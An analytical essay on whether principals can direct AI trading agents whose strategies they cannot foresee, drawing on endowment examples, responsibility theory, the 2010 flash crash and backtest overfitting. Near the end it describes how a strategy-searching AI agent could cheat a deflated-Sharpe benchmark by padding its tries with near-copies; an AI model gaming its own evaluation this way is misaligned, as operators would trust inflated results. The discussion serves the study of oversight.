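# Predicting the consequences of an AI agent's strategy as a precondition for directing it

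## What it means to direct an agent whose strategy cannot be predicted

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal someone has set for it. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Economists have long called clients and business owners principals, and the brokers and managers who act for them agents. They study what goes wrong when an agent has other interests and knows more than the principal does. AI agents add another difficulty. Even when an agent pursues exactly the goal in its instructions, the principal may have no idea what the agent's strategy will lead to. People disagree about whether a principal in that position is directing the agent at all.

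Suppose the trustees of a college endowment hand its portfolio to an AI agent. They set a return target of 5 per cent a year above inflation, a ceiling of 12 per cent on annual volatility (roughly the size of a typical year's swing in returns), and a list of companies, mostly tobacco firms and weapons makers, whose shares the agent may not hold. Every month they get a report of holdings, trades and returns. They can read every line of it but can't use it to predict what the agent will do next month, or what it would do if a large bank failed.

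American law already covers delegating to a human manager whose strategy cannot be predicted. Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Delegation of management and investment functions* (2009), the state's enactment of a uniform law on endowments, requires an institution to take care in selecting the manager, setting the scope and terms of the work, and periodically reviewing the manager's actions. An institution that does so is not liable for the manager's decisions. The section does not require anyone to forecast the manager's strategy, but it holds the manager to a duty of reasonable care and subjects the manager to the jurisdiction of the state's courts. Software can't owe a duty or be sued, though the company that sells it might, so the statute only weakly supports the idea that trustees can also skip the forecast when they use an AI agent.

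The target, the ceiling and the list of banned holdings make up the mandate, the written goal and constraints a principal gives an agent. The strategy is how the agent chooses actions as circumstances change. Selling government bonds on a particular Tuesday is an action, while whatever makes the agent sell bonds when interest rates rise and hold them when rates fall is part of its strategy.

A principal directs an agent if they can choose, through their instructions, which consequences come about. Whether they can depends on what would have happened under different instructions. If the market rises 20 per cent and the endowment beats its target, the trustees get what they wanted, but almost any portfolio would have beaten the target too. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines control as the ability to set attainable goals "that are not a foregone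 conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. On this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it is a foregone conclusion, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because they could not win reliably.

Foresight is the ability to predict, better than chance and before the strategy runs, consequences the principal cares about. The predictions can be rough. A trustee has some foresight if they can say that the agent has about a one in ten chance of breaching the volatility ceiling this year, and their estimates of this kind are roughly right. Timing matters more than precision because some actions cannot be undone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives making a financial trade and deleting a database as examples of irreversible tasks. If a trustee first learns about a ruinous trade from the monthly report, it is too late to stop it.

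### Three things a principal might predict

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, imagines a lift system that learns to adapt to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and the company loses a good deal of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would do at that moment, but it might have been able to prove that the algorithm would eventually minimise overall waiting time. That proof would not rule out the missed meeting, because minimising overall waiting time does not limit how long any one person waits.

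A principal might try to predict an agent's individual actions, its success on the stated goal, or the consequences the goal does not mention. People who say that AI is unpredictable often mean only that its actions are. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which specific actions a system will take, even when we know its final goals. It also gives a short proof for systems smarter than any person: someone who could accurately predict such a system's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption.

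*Keep the Future Human* (2023) observes that nobody can predict the moves of a top chess program, since they would then be able to beat it, but that anyone playing it can predict they will lose. The proof is about single decisions and doesn't rule out predicting the outcome, and *On Controllability of AI* allows that statistical predictions can still do better than chance. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) compares the situation to physics, where we can usually predict the outcome of a common process without following particular atoms.

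The trustees want some reason to expect that the agent will meet its target. They have little interest in predicting individual trades, because if they could do that, they could place the trades themselves and save the fee. Predictions of success are less reliable for a trading agent than for a chess program, because a market's participants and rules change, but no one on either side of the dispute thinks the trustees should sign without any grounds for expecting success.

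The mandate also leaves out things that matter to the college. The agent might put most of the money into assets that take a year to sell, so that the college cannot pay its scholarships in September. It might sell other investors a kind of insurance against market crashes, which could bring in a small, steady income, keep measured volatility low, and meet the target and the ceiling for years, then lose a third of the fund in a week. Each trade could look reasonable on its own. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI secretary that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal is reasonable (the slot is taken, the topic is peripheral), but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group cares a great deal about supervising students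 but had never thought to write that down.

Most of the dispute about foresight is about consequences like these. An instruction does little to prevent a harm that nobody had in mind when writing it, and a test before launch will usually measure what the goal mentions. The mandate also leaves out more when the agent can do more. *Keep the Future Human* notes that a chess program will not generally do anything but play chess, whereas the range of tasks, the behaviour and the results of general-purpose AI can all be unpredictable. An agent that can only send orders to one brokerage account is more like the chess program. If it could also send email and borrow money, it could surprise the trustees in many more ways.

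### Why open code does not make a strategy readable

A strategy is opaque when the principal cannot see its rules, or can see them but not understand them. Quantitative funds, which trade on the output of statistical models, are a familiar example. Their investors see returns and perhaps a page about the general approach. The funds keep the rest secret because a signal stops making money once enough rivals trade on it.

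But the vendor could give the trustees the code. If the strategy combines fifty signals with fixed weights, a patient trustee can work through it and learn, for example, that a higher oil price means fewer airline shares. If the effect of each signal instead depends on the level of another, there are 1,225 pairs to consider, and 19,600 sets of three if the dependence goes one step further. The code may still fit on a few pages, but a trustee can follow any line of it and still not know what the whole strategy will do.

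Neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting numerical weights, go well past this. A large one has billions of weights, and the programmer wrote none of them. Matthias contrasts them with older expert systems, whose rules a person could inspect and correct one at a time. He argued that people can find out what a network has learned only by feeding it test cases and watching the output, and that they cannot look up what it has failed to learn. Interpretability researchers have since found ways to read off part of what a network represents, so his term "black boxes" is too strong today, but this is still far from being able to forecast a strategy.

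Retraining makes the problem worse. Matthias points out that a system that keeps learning in use has no finished version to check, and that it must make mistakes because it learns by trial and error. Even trustees who understood the agent in March might be wrong about it by June. Many current agents do not learn continuously, but their vendors periodically replace the underlying model, so the trustees' knowledge still goes out of date.

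This problem is separate from the unpredictability of markets. With a rule such as "sell any share that falls 10 per cent in a month", the trustees can predict what the agent will do if a given share falls, even though they can't predict which shares they will own next year, because nobody knows next year's prices. With an opaque strategy they lose that conditional forecast too, and it is the one they need if they are worried about a bank failure. Anyone who has the code can still run it on past or invented prices, which is why people so often simulate a strategy instead of reading its code.

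### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers met a version of this problem in the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners and several governments had demanded "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but nobody had a detailed account of what the phrase meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one, starting from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, according to which people control their actions when the process behind those actions responds to reasons and is their own. They extended both requirements to actions that people carry out through machines and arrived at two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

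Under tracking, the system's behaviour varies with the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them. The test is how the system would behave if those reasons or facts changed. For example, the agent should sell its shares in a mining company if the trustees add that company to the banned list, and it should respond if a toymaker in the portfolio starts making parts for military drones. Good results are not enough to show tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error but was found to be relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. Similarly, the endowment's agent could avoid tobacco shares for years because they were doing badly, then buy them when they recovered.

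Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, both (a) what the system can do and the possible effects of its use and (b) that other people may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The same person has to meet both requirements. An engineer at the vendor might know how badly the agent handles a bank failure but regard that as the trustees' business, while the trustees accept responsibility but overrate the agent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and conclude that nobody then satisfies the tracing condition.

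Only half (a) of tracing requires foresight, and the requirement is limited. Someone must understand the system's *possible* effects, but they need not be able to say which will occur, and they need not be the principal. If the vendor's engineer has this understanding and also accepts responsibility for what the agent does, the endowment's agent passes tracing even if the trustees know nothing about those effects.

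Tracking concerns how the system behaves, not what anybody knows about it, but showing that a system meets this condition takes evidence very close to what a forecast needs. The system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to human reasons. To demonstrate that the agent would drop the toymaker, someone needs evidence about how it would behave in situations that have not come up.

### Two opposing answers

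On one view, a principal who cannot foresee what an agent will do is not directing it. Matthias argues that people are responsible for a machine only if they control it, and that they control it only if they know enough to choose among its effects. An ordinary operating manual makes this possible by specifying how the machine will respond to what, so the operator can handle it "in a predictable manner". A learning machine has no such manual. He thinks statistics cannot replace one, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their optimum does not rule out the error that strands someone. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, take a related premise from control theory, that controlling a system depends on knowing it and getting enough feedback from it. On this view, the trustees chose the wording of a mandate but not its consequences, because they could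 not have said what would follow from a different wording.

On the other view, goals, limits and correction are enough to direct an agent. Chin and colleagues hold that people can be in control, meaning that they set and achieve their goals, without having control over the AI itself. Baum and colleagues describe how that might work with an agent. Before the agent starts, the principal writes down its purposes, the bounds of its authority, the values it should weigh and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back to a human. Afterwards the principal reviews what the agent did and revises the document, and the cycle repeats. If harm occurs, they ask whether the document was adequate to the principal's role, not whether the principal foresaw the particular act. The principal still owes an explanation for a harm that no one could have foreseen, because the principal could have taken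 precautions against harms of that type. They work this out for a single human principal and leave institutions, which would include an endowment, to further work. On this view, the trustees direct the agent if their instructions change what it does, if it stays within its limits, and if they correct the mandate when a monthly report shows something they did not want.

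## Whether setting the goal is enough

Even if the endowment's agent respects its target, its ceiling and its list of banned holdings, the trustees arguably aren't directing it. To direct something is to choose among the consequences it could have, and nobody can choose between two instructions for their consequences without some expectation of what each will bring. A principal with no such expectation has chosen only the wording of the mandate, and that choice is arbitrary with respect to everything the mandate leaves out.

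The middle step is open to challenge because an instruction can affect a consequence without letting the principal choose it. Someone flipping unlabelled switches in a strange house affects which lights come on, but can't turn on the porch light on purpose. The trustees are in the same position if raising the volatility ceiling from 12 to 14 per cent would change how much of the fund is in assets that take a year to sell, but they don't know whether that amount would rise or fall.

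### Two mandates with the same target

Suppose the trustees have two draft mandates. Under either one, the agent will reach the return target, which is worth 10 units to the college. Under one of them, the agent will also tie up so much money that the college can't pay its scholarships in September, a harm of 8 units. The trustees can't tell which draft that is. If they pick at random, they get 10 half the time and 2 the other half, or 6 on average.

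If they have a forecast that picks out the harmless draft with probability q, their average becomes 10 − 8(1 − q). A forecast that is right three times in four raises the average to 8, and a perfect one raises it to 10. At q = 0.5, the forecast is no better than a coin flip, and the average is 6, the same as without a forecast.

The agent hits the target in every one of these cases. The trustees are directing it on returns, since they might well have got a lower return if they had asked for one. But they are not directing it on the scholarships, and they could not tell this from their record of returns. I think the main lesson is that direction is specific to each consequence, so a principal can fully direct an agent on one and not at all on another.

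If the bad draft would harm the college by 30 instead of 8, choosing without a forecast would yield −5 on average, and the trustees would do better not to hire the agent at all. They would break even with a forecast that is right two times in three. With one that is right nine times in ten, they would average 7, and hiring the agent would be a good idea again.

The example is slightly biased in favor of forecasting. It assumes that exactly one draft is harmful. If both were, a forecast wouldn't help the trustees choose between them, though it might stop them from signing either. The example also leaves out the option of writing a better draft. The trustees could require the agent to keep a fifth of the fund in assets it can sell within a month. They could do this without knowing anything about the agent's strategy, but only if they had already thought of the harm to the scholarships.

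### A rule that anyone could read

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 suggests that this problem isn't limited to opaque strategies. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. American regulators traced the crash to a selling program whose rule fits in one sentence.

MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Worries about European debt had unsettled markets all day, and buyers were scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-Minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The company's program was set to target a selling rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's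 trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

Volume is usually a fair sign of how many buyers there are, but it wasn't that afternoon. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the first contracts, then began selling them and passing them back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The program's rule counted all of this as volume. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program with such a rule sells 1,800 in the next. If traders pass those same contracts around three times, it sells 5,400, even though there are no new buyers.

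The E-Mini fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, until an automatic five-second halt at the Chicago exchange gave buyers time to come back. While the E-Mini recovered, some individual shares ran out of buyers or sellers and traded for as little as a penny or as much as $100,000. The program kept selling until about 2:51 and finished the order in 20 minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of a large order, using manual trades and algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume.

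So the company had two ways of reaching the same target, and they differed in a way the target didn't cover. People could read both without interpreting a neural network. An Oxford thesis, *Regulating algorithmic trading in the new capital markets* (2020), lists the belief that simpler execution algorithms carry less risk among the misconceptions behind the European Union's trading rules.

Whether the order caused the crash is disputed. The press widely identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company replied that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily, and that the E-Mini had rallied while it was selling. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) give this some support in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*. They put the order at about 1.5 per cent of an average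 day's volume. By conventional estimates, a sale of that size would lower prices by 0.03 per cent, and by their own model, which allows for much larger effects, by 0.61 per cent. The actual fall was 5.12 per cent. They suggest that the speed of the selling may have made the fall worse.

American authorities later accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", or placing orders he didn't intend to let go through. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, checked this against the full millisecond-by-millisecond record of orders. They found that orders as far from the market price as Sarao's had almost no relation to later price movements. In their simulation, a large sell order combined with the day's unsettled conditions was enough to produce a crash, so they agree with the regulators' staff. They caution, however, that nobody can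 rerun the day or inspect the other firms' algorithms. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, point instead to a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in line across exchanges. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, a statement by one of the futures regulator's own commissioners, read the staff report as showing that there was "no one culprit".

The order was probably a trigger for the crash, but only in combination with the day's other conditions. The argument from choice depends little on who is right. If the order did cause the crash, the seller failed to foresee what a one-line rule would do. Even if it didn't, specialists with complete trading records spent years disagreeing about the rule's effects, and the seller had no such records at 2:32.

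Some foresight was still possible, though. Aldrich and colleagues argue that no one could have foreseen a crash as a result of Sarao's orders, but the fund company's decision was a different case. On a day when buyers were scarce, it was choosing between a program with price limits and one without. It could prefer the program with limits without predicting a 5 per cent fall, as long as it expected the other to be more likely to do damage.

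### Surgeons, fund managers and generals

One reply to the argument from choice is that people often delegate to experts without being able to predict what they will do. A patient can't say where the surgeon will cut, and most investors couldn't reconstruct a single decision by their fund manager. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) gives a military example. In 1863 General Ulysses S. Grant planned to take Vicksburg by marching deep into enemy territory and abandoning his supply lines. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman thought the plan was reckless and expected it to fail, but he carried out his part because he knew and trusted Grant, and Grant captured the city.

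(Sherman was the one taking orders, so the case is about trusting a strategy one can't follow more than about directing it. But a commander who acts on an AI system's plan would be in much the same spot, and that is the situation Hill and Blair are worried about.)

The reply is right that a principal need not predict methods. But the patient can predict outcomes, which is the foresight that matters here. They can find out, for example, that two in a hundred people have a serious complication after this operation, and decide against it. This knowledge comes from the surgeon's track record, professional norms, liability and a shared background with the surgeon. An AI agent has only some of these.

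An AI agent can have a track record, sometimes a longer one than any human's, because many copies can work at once. But a vendor can replace the model underneath an agent overnight, so the record may not apply to the new model, whereas a surgeon who has done 2,000 operations is still the same surgeon next month. A record also covers only what somebody thought to write down. Hospitals count infections and deaths, even though patients don't mention them in their instructions. If the vendor of a trading agent publishes only returns and volatility, its record won't help the trustees predict how the agent's strategy will affect scholarships.

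Professional norms cover what a mandate leaves out, so a patient doesn't have to tell a surgeon to leave the healthy kidney alone. Vendors try to give AI models something similar through alignment training, which adjusts a model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm. But Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, points out that the organisation using the model can't properly see these values or renegotiate them. It can change the prompts and the workflow, but the vendor sets the limits within which those changes have any effect. Park gave 20 two-option decisions to one of Meta's Llama models before and after alignment training. After training, the model was much less able to switch its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason. Leading commercial models were about as rigid, or more so. By Park's measure, the shift needed to reverse a recommendation roughly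 triples when the model's default preference for one option rises from 90 to 99 per cent.

Foresight may be necessary for directing a model, but it isn't sufficient. If a model recommends the same option whatever the trustees tell it, they can predict its recommendation perfectly but can't change it with their instructions.

Liability lets a client rely on someone else's foresight. A fund manager who may have to pay for a harm has a reason to predict it, even if the client never considers it. With an AI agent, the vendor might take over this role. However, Yadav (2020) argues that the liability framework of securities law looks fragile once trading is automated, because a single weak link can impose outsize costs. A small software company could owe far more than it could ever pay, which would also weaken its reason to be careful.

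Shared background also helps people predict each other, as it could for Grant and Sherman, who had served together. A patient can guess much of what a surgeon will avoid because both know what pain is and have a similar idea of what counts as getting better. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can describe human concerns very well, but the trustees can't tell from this how much weight the agent will give those concerns in its choices. Hill and Blair don't expect explanations to close the gap. They propose giving the same problem to several independently developed AI systems, much as artillery units check independently calculated firing data against each other, and calling in a human when the answers diverge. This should catch mistakes peculiar to one system, but it would be less effective against mistakes the systems share. If the systems are asked only how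 to reach 5 per cent above inflation, their agreement is no evidence about the scholarships.

The expert cases therefore support only the claim that people can direct an expert whose methods they don't understand if they have other grounds for expecting the consequences to be acceptable. This is weaker than the claim they are usually cited for. Of the four grounds, track record carries over best to AI agents, but it is evidence only about the kinds of situations it covers.

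### Who decides when the agent knows more

The trustees' right to overrule the agent doesn't settle who is in charge. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board, but the board may in practice follow the executives, who in turn often approve whatever the divisions propose.

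In their model, a principal and an agent each try to find out what a set of possible projects is worth. The principal succeeds with probability E and the agent with probability e. An informed principal picks her own favourite project, worth B to her. If she is uninformed and the agent is informed, the agent recommends *his* favourite, which is worth some fraction α of B to her on average. She accepts, because picking for herself in ignorance could turn out much worse. Before subtracting the cost of her own research, she can expect

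E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

If a busy principal has E = 0.1, her agent has e = 0.9, B is 10 and α is 0.7, she gets about 6.7 on average. Her own choice prevails 10 per cent of the time and the agent's 81 per cent. In the remaining 9 per cent, neither knows anything and nothing happens. She has all the formal authority but very little real authority. She would still be foolish to stop accepting the agent's proposals, because without them she would get only 1 on average.

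This describes the trustees' monthly meeting rather well. Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgent decisions shift real authority to the subordinate, and an agent that trades all day creates plenty of both. One reason they welcome the shift is that human subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when they don't expect to be overruled. It isn't obvious that an AI agent needs that encouragement.

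The more serious difference is in α, the extent to which the agent's favourite options serve the principal. The model assumes that α is positive and that the principal knows it, which is why she can safely accept proposals blindly. When the agent's strategy is opaque, she doesn't know how well those options serve her.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) consider a principal who is unsure about an agent's accuracy (how good its beliefs are), alignment (how close its values are to hers) and reach (which options and problems it will face). They prove that she should be willing to hand over any decision, whatever it is, only if learning the agent's beliefs and values would lead her to adopt its preferences between actions. This requires near-perfect alignment. But for a particular kind of decision, she can tolerate a good deal of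 misalignment if the agent is sufficiently better informed than she is or can reach better options.

One of their examples has Alice deciding whether to open a box that holds −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. She gets 0 if she leaves it shut and 2 on average if she opens it, so on her own she would open it. Bob can first look into a different box and rule out one of the three amounts. If he shared Alice's values, letting him decide would raise her average to about 2.33. But Bob values every amount in the box either 4 higher or 3 lower than she does, and she can't tell which. In the first case he always opens the box, so she still averages 2. In the second he opens it only after seeing the −5 in the other box, which lowers her average to about 1.83. Averaged over the two cases, she can expect about 1.92 if Bob decides and 2 if she does, so she should keep the decision.

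Bob's greater reach can instead leave Alice better off. In another example, he has the same beliefs and values as Alice, but he can open her three boxes and two more that contain only gains. Her average per box rises from about 0.67 to 1.9, so she would still be better off if Bob charged her 1 per box. Herrmann and colleagues add that greater reach can also make things much worse if the extra options are bad.

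This partly supports both sides of the dispute. Alice never predicts what Bob will do on a given occasion, as the optimists have said. But she does need foresight about averages, because she must have probabilities for the problems he will meet and for how he will handle them. Her payoffs must also include everything she cares about, whether or not she told Bob about it. The theory also assumes that both parties maximise expected utility, and its authors concede that this rarely holds in practice, particularly for neural networks. A principal also cannot always learn the probabilities from experience, because trial and error becomes less of an option as the stakes rise.

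It is also a theory of when to delegate, which is a separate question from when someone is directing. Alice is right to send Bob to the boxes she can't reach even if he makes every decision there. The trustees might likewise be right to hire an agent they don't direct in any strong sense, just as people sensibly invest in index funds without choosing the shares.

### Doing only what the user would approve

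Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, proposed building agents so that the problem hardly comes up. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, he describes agents that take the actions their user would approve of, one at a time, rather than pursuing a distant goal by whatever means work. In chess, a person can have a preference about winning the game or a narrower one about the next move, such as thinking that castling looks best. An act-based agent follows the preference about the next move.

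Christiano argues that this approach tolerates mistakes. An agent needs only a very vague understanding of people to work out that its user would not approve of being killed. An agent that somewhat misunderstands its user will still tend to ask what to do and avoid manipulating the answer, which gives the user a chance to correct its remaining mistakes. An agent with a slightly wrong long-term goal has no comparable reason to ask.

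Christiano acknowledges the drawback that such agents "only have as much foresight as the user". If people can't understand how an action helps them, the agent doesn't take it. So users have to be wise themselves, and roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems. Christiano thought this might be realistic, because users could get help from other act-based agents or pass the job to people they trust, and it would be fine if they needed days to evaluate a decision the AI made in seconds.

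Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an agent, Arthur, that acts on the ratings its overseer, Hugh, would give after thinking at length, with powerful computers, many assistants and even the benefit of hindsight. Christiano expected this to capture most of the benefits of goal-directed behaviour. But to act on what Hugh would say after seeing the results, Arthur has to predict those results. Hugh may get better performance this way, but he again relies on forecasts that he can't make himself.

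Because the trustees' foresight is limited, an act-based agent would pass up profitable trades that they couldn't follow. It might also make harmful trades that they would approve. Trustees who don't see the danger in selling insurance against market crashes, for example, would approve it every time.

How much performance they would give up depends on how far the best strategies are from those people can evaluate. Hill and Blair think this gap grows as AI gets more creative, and cite a move the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move turned out to be pivotal, but a program limited to moves that Go masters approved of on sight would not have played it, because they at first thought it was a mistake.

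The two mandates can be used to quantify this. Suppose that a strategy the trustees fully understand is worth 7 to them and has no hidden harm. An opaque strategy is worth 10, but one of its two drafts also does the college a hidden harm of 8. Choosing between the drafts at random yields 6 on average, so the trustees should take the strategy they understand, even though it is worth less than the harmless opaque draft. The opaque strategy becomes the better choice once their forecasts of which draft is harmful are right more than five times in eight. If the hidden harm is 30, they need to be right more than nine times in ten.

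## What backtests can predict about an opaque trading strategy

Trustees who want to predict what a trading strategy will do usually ask the vendor for a backtest, a simulation of the strategy on past market data. A backtest could show which of the trustees' two draft mandates is harmful, depending on what they measure, but most people measure returns.

The simulation needs a record of past prices and of anything else the strategy uses, such as news or company accounts. On each simulated day, the program gives the strategy only the information that existed by then. It fills the strategy's orders at the next recorded price, subtracts trading costs and updates the holdings. Ten years of data yield about 2,500 daily returns, which the vendor summarizes in a few statistics.

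The most popular statistic is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. A fund that earns 6 percentage points a year more than Treasury bills, with 12 per cent volatility, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Another is drawdown, the fall in a portfolio's value from its latest peak. If a fund grows from $100 million to $150 million and then drops to $120 million, its drawdown is 20 per cent, even though it is still worth more than at the start.

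*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes a strategy's in-sample performance, on the data its designers used, from its out-of-sample performance, on data they did not use. A vendor can get out-of-sample results by setting aside the last few years of data, or by publishing the strategy and waiting. Waiting is more convincing, because anyone designing a strategy today already knows that shares crashed in March 2020.

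### The best of many tries

Suppose a financial adviser writes to 10,240 people about a share, telling half of them that it will rise and the other half that it will fall. A month later the adviser writes again, but only to those who got the correct prediction, and splits them in half the same way. After ten rounds, ten people have seen ten correct predictions in a row. *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) uses this example to explain what happens when a vendor tests thousands of variants of a strategy and presents the best, which the vendor may do in good faith.

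The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Over one year of data, the measured Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill is roughly a normal random variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If someone tries N such strategies, and they are independent of each other, the best of them will on average land about

(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

standard deviations above the mean. Here γ ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, e ≈ 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For N = 10, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and 1.79, and the formula gives 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79 ≈ 1.57. For N = 100 they are 2.33 and 2.68, and the result is about 2.53.

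So after ten tries, a vendor can expect to have a worthless strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.57, which would be excellent for a real fund. A longer backtest helps, but not very much, because the expected maximum shrinks only with the square root of the number of years. With five years of data, 45 tries bring the best Sharpe ratio to about 1, and with ten years, 100 tries bring it to 0.8.

Setting data aside doesn't solve the problem either, since a vendor who tries enough variants will find one that does well by luck on both the data used to choose it and the data set aside. Bailey, Ger and colleagues built an online tool to show how easy it is to overfit, which means fitting a strategy to chance patterns in one dataset. The tool generates random, unpredictable prices and searches for the best day of the month to trade, holding period and point at which to cut losses. In one run, the best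 rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the prices used to choose it and −0.18 on a new series. Across 400 runs, the selected rules' ratios centred on 0.9 in-sample and zero out-of-sample.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction for this kind of selection, which also allows for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. It replaces zero as the benchmark with SR₀, the Sharpe ratio that the luckiest of N unskilled strategies would be expected to reach. SR₀ is the expression above multiplied by √V, where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the tries. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

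Φ( (SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + ((γ₄ − 1)/4)SR²) ),

where SR is the strategy's measured Sharpe ratio per period, T is the number of returns, γ₃ is their skewness (negative if big losses are more common than big gains) and γ₄ is their kurtosis (higher if extreme returns are common). A value of 0.95 means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio was only SR₀ would do this well just 5 per cent of the time.

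For example, a strategy might have an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, with normally distributed returns. If it was the only strategy the vendor tried, its deflated Sharpe ratio is above 0.999. If it was the best of 100, and their Sharpe ratios varied only as much as luck would produce, the benchmark rises to 1.13 and the deflated Sharpe ratio drops to 0.79. The backtest is the same in both cases, so the trustees can't tell them apart without knowing how many strategies the vendor tried.

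Two recent papers show how much this matters. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) tested 901 ways of trading PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 0.28 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.42, so luck could easily explain its performance. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) counted 545 trials and had only 139 days of test data. The benchmark Sharpe ratio was therefore 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year, far above what any of its strategies achieved.

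AI agents make the number of backtests harder to trust. Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, points out that an agent which proposes, tests and refines strategies in a loop runs dozens of backtests before its operator sees any results. In a follow-up, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), he had the agent run 37 searches of up to 100 candidates each, in which a strategy had to beat a benchmark that accounted for the search's earlier tries. Of these searches, 36 reported no strategy, while all 16 searches without this requirement reported one. Neither group's strategies did distinguishably better than zero out of sample.

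Gençay also found a way for an agent to cheat. Adding mediocre near-copies of strategies it has already tried raises N but lowers V, and the change in V usually has the larger effect. After 100 tries, one more average result lowers the benchmark by about 0.4 per cent. He proposes setting a minimum for V or never letting the benchmark fall. Even when an agent reports its tries honestly, the right value of N is debatable. In his searches, 100 tries amounted to only 6 to 8 independent ones because so many of the strategies were alike. The best of seven independent unskilled strategies should land about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the best of 100, so a correction that treats all 100 as independent may be too strict.

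### What carried over to new data

Quantopian was a website where people wrote and tested trading algorithms. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these algorithms with at least six months of later performance. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5 per cent of the variation in later performance (R² < 0.025), according to the abstract and excerpts in Quantpedia's *Quantopian’s Academic Paper About In vs. Out-of-Sample Performance of Trading Algorithms*. The more backtests a user had run, the further the strategy fell short of its backtest.

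Volatility, maximum drawdown and whether the strategy hedged its positions were more informative about later performance. A machine-learning model that combined many features of the backtests reached an R² of 0.17 on strategies it had not been trained on. Wiecki and colleagues warn that the model may simply have learned which types of strategy suited the months in question. This result is about using past risk to predict later performance, not about predicting risk itself.

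Antti Suhonen, Matthias Lennkh and Fabrice Perez (2017) examined 215 rule-based strategies that investment banks had promoted to clients. According to MathInvestor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), they started from a database of about 3,000 strategies and kept those with enough data, averaging 10.7 years of backtest and 4.6 years of live operation. The median Sharpe ratio fell by 73 per cent after launch. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* gives the medians as 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live.

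Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* adds that only 18 of the 215 strategies matched or beat their backtests, and that 65 had a negative Sharpe ratio once live. The most complex strategies lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest, which is a problem for anyone judging an opaque strategy by its backtest. Sharpe ratios fell because returns were lower. Higher volatility could explain the fall only if a typical strategy had become about four times as volatile as in its backtest, which didn't happen.

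(Overfitting need not explain the whole fall. Other investors may have copied the strategies, and the live period included the 2008 financial crisis. The study can't fully separate these causes, but a client who relied on the backtest was wrong about returns whichever was to blame.)

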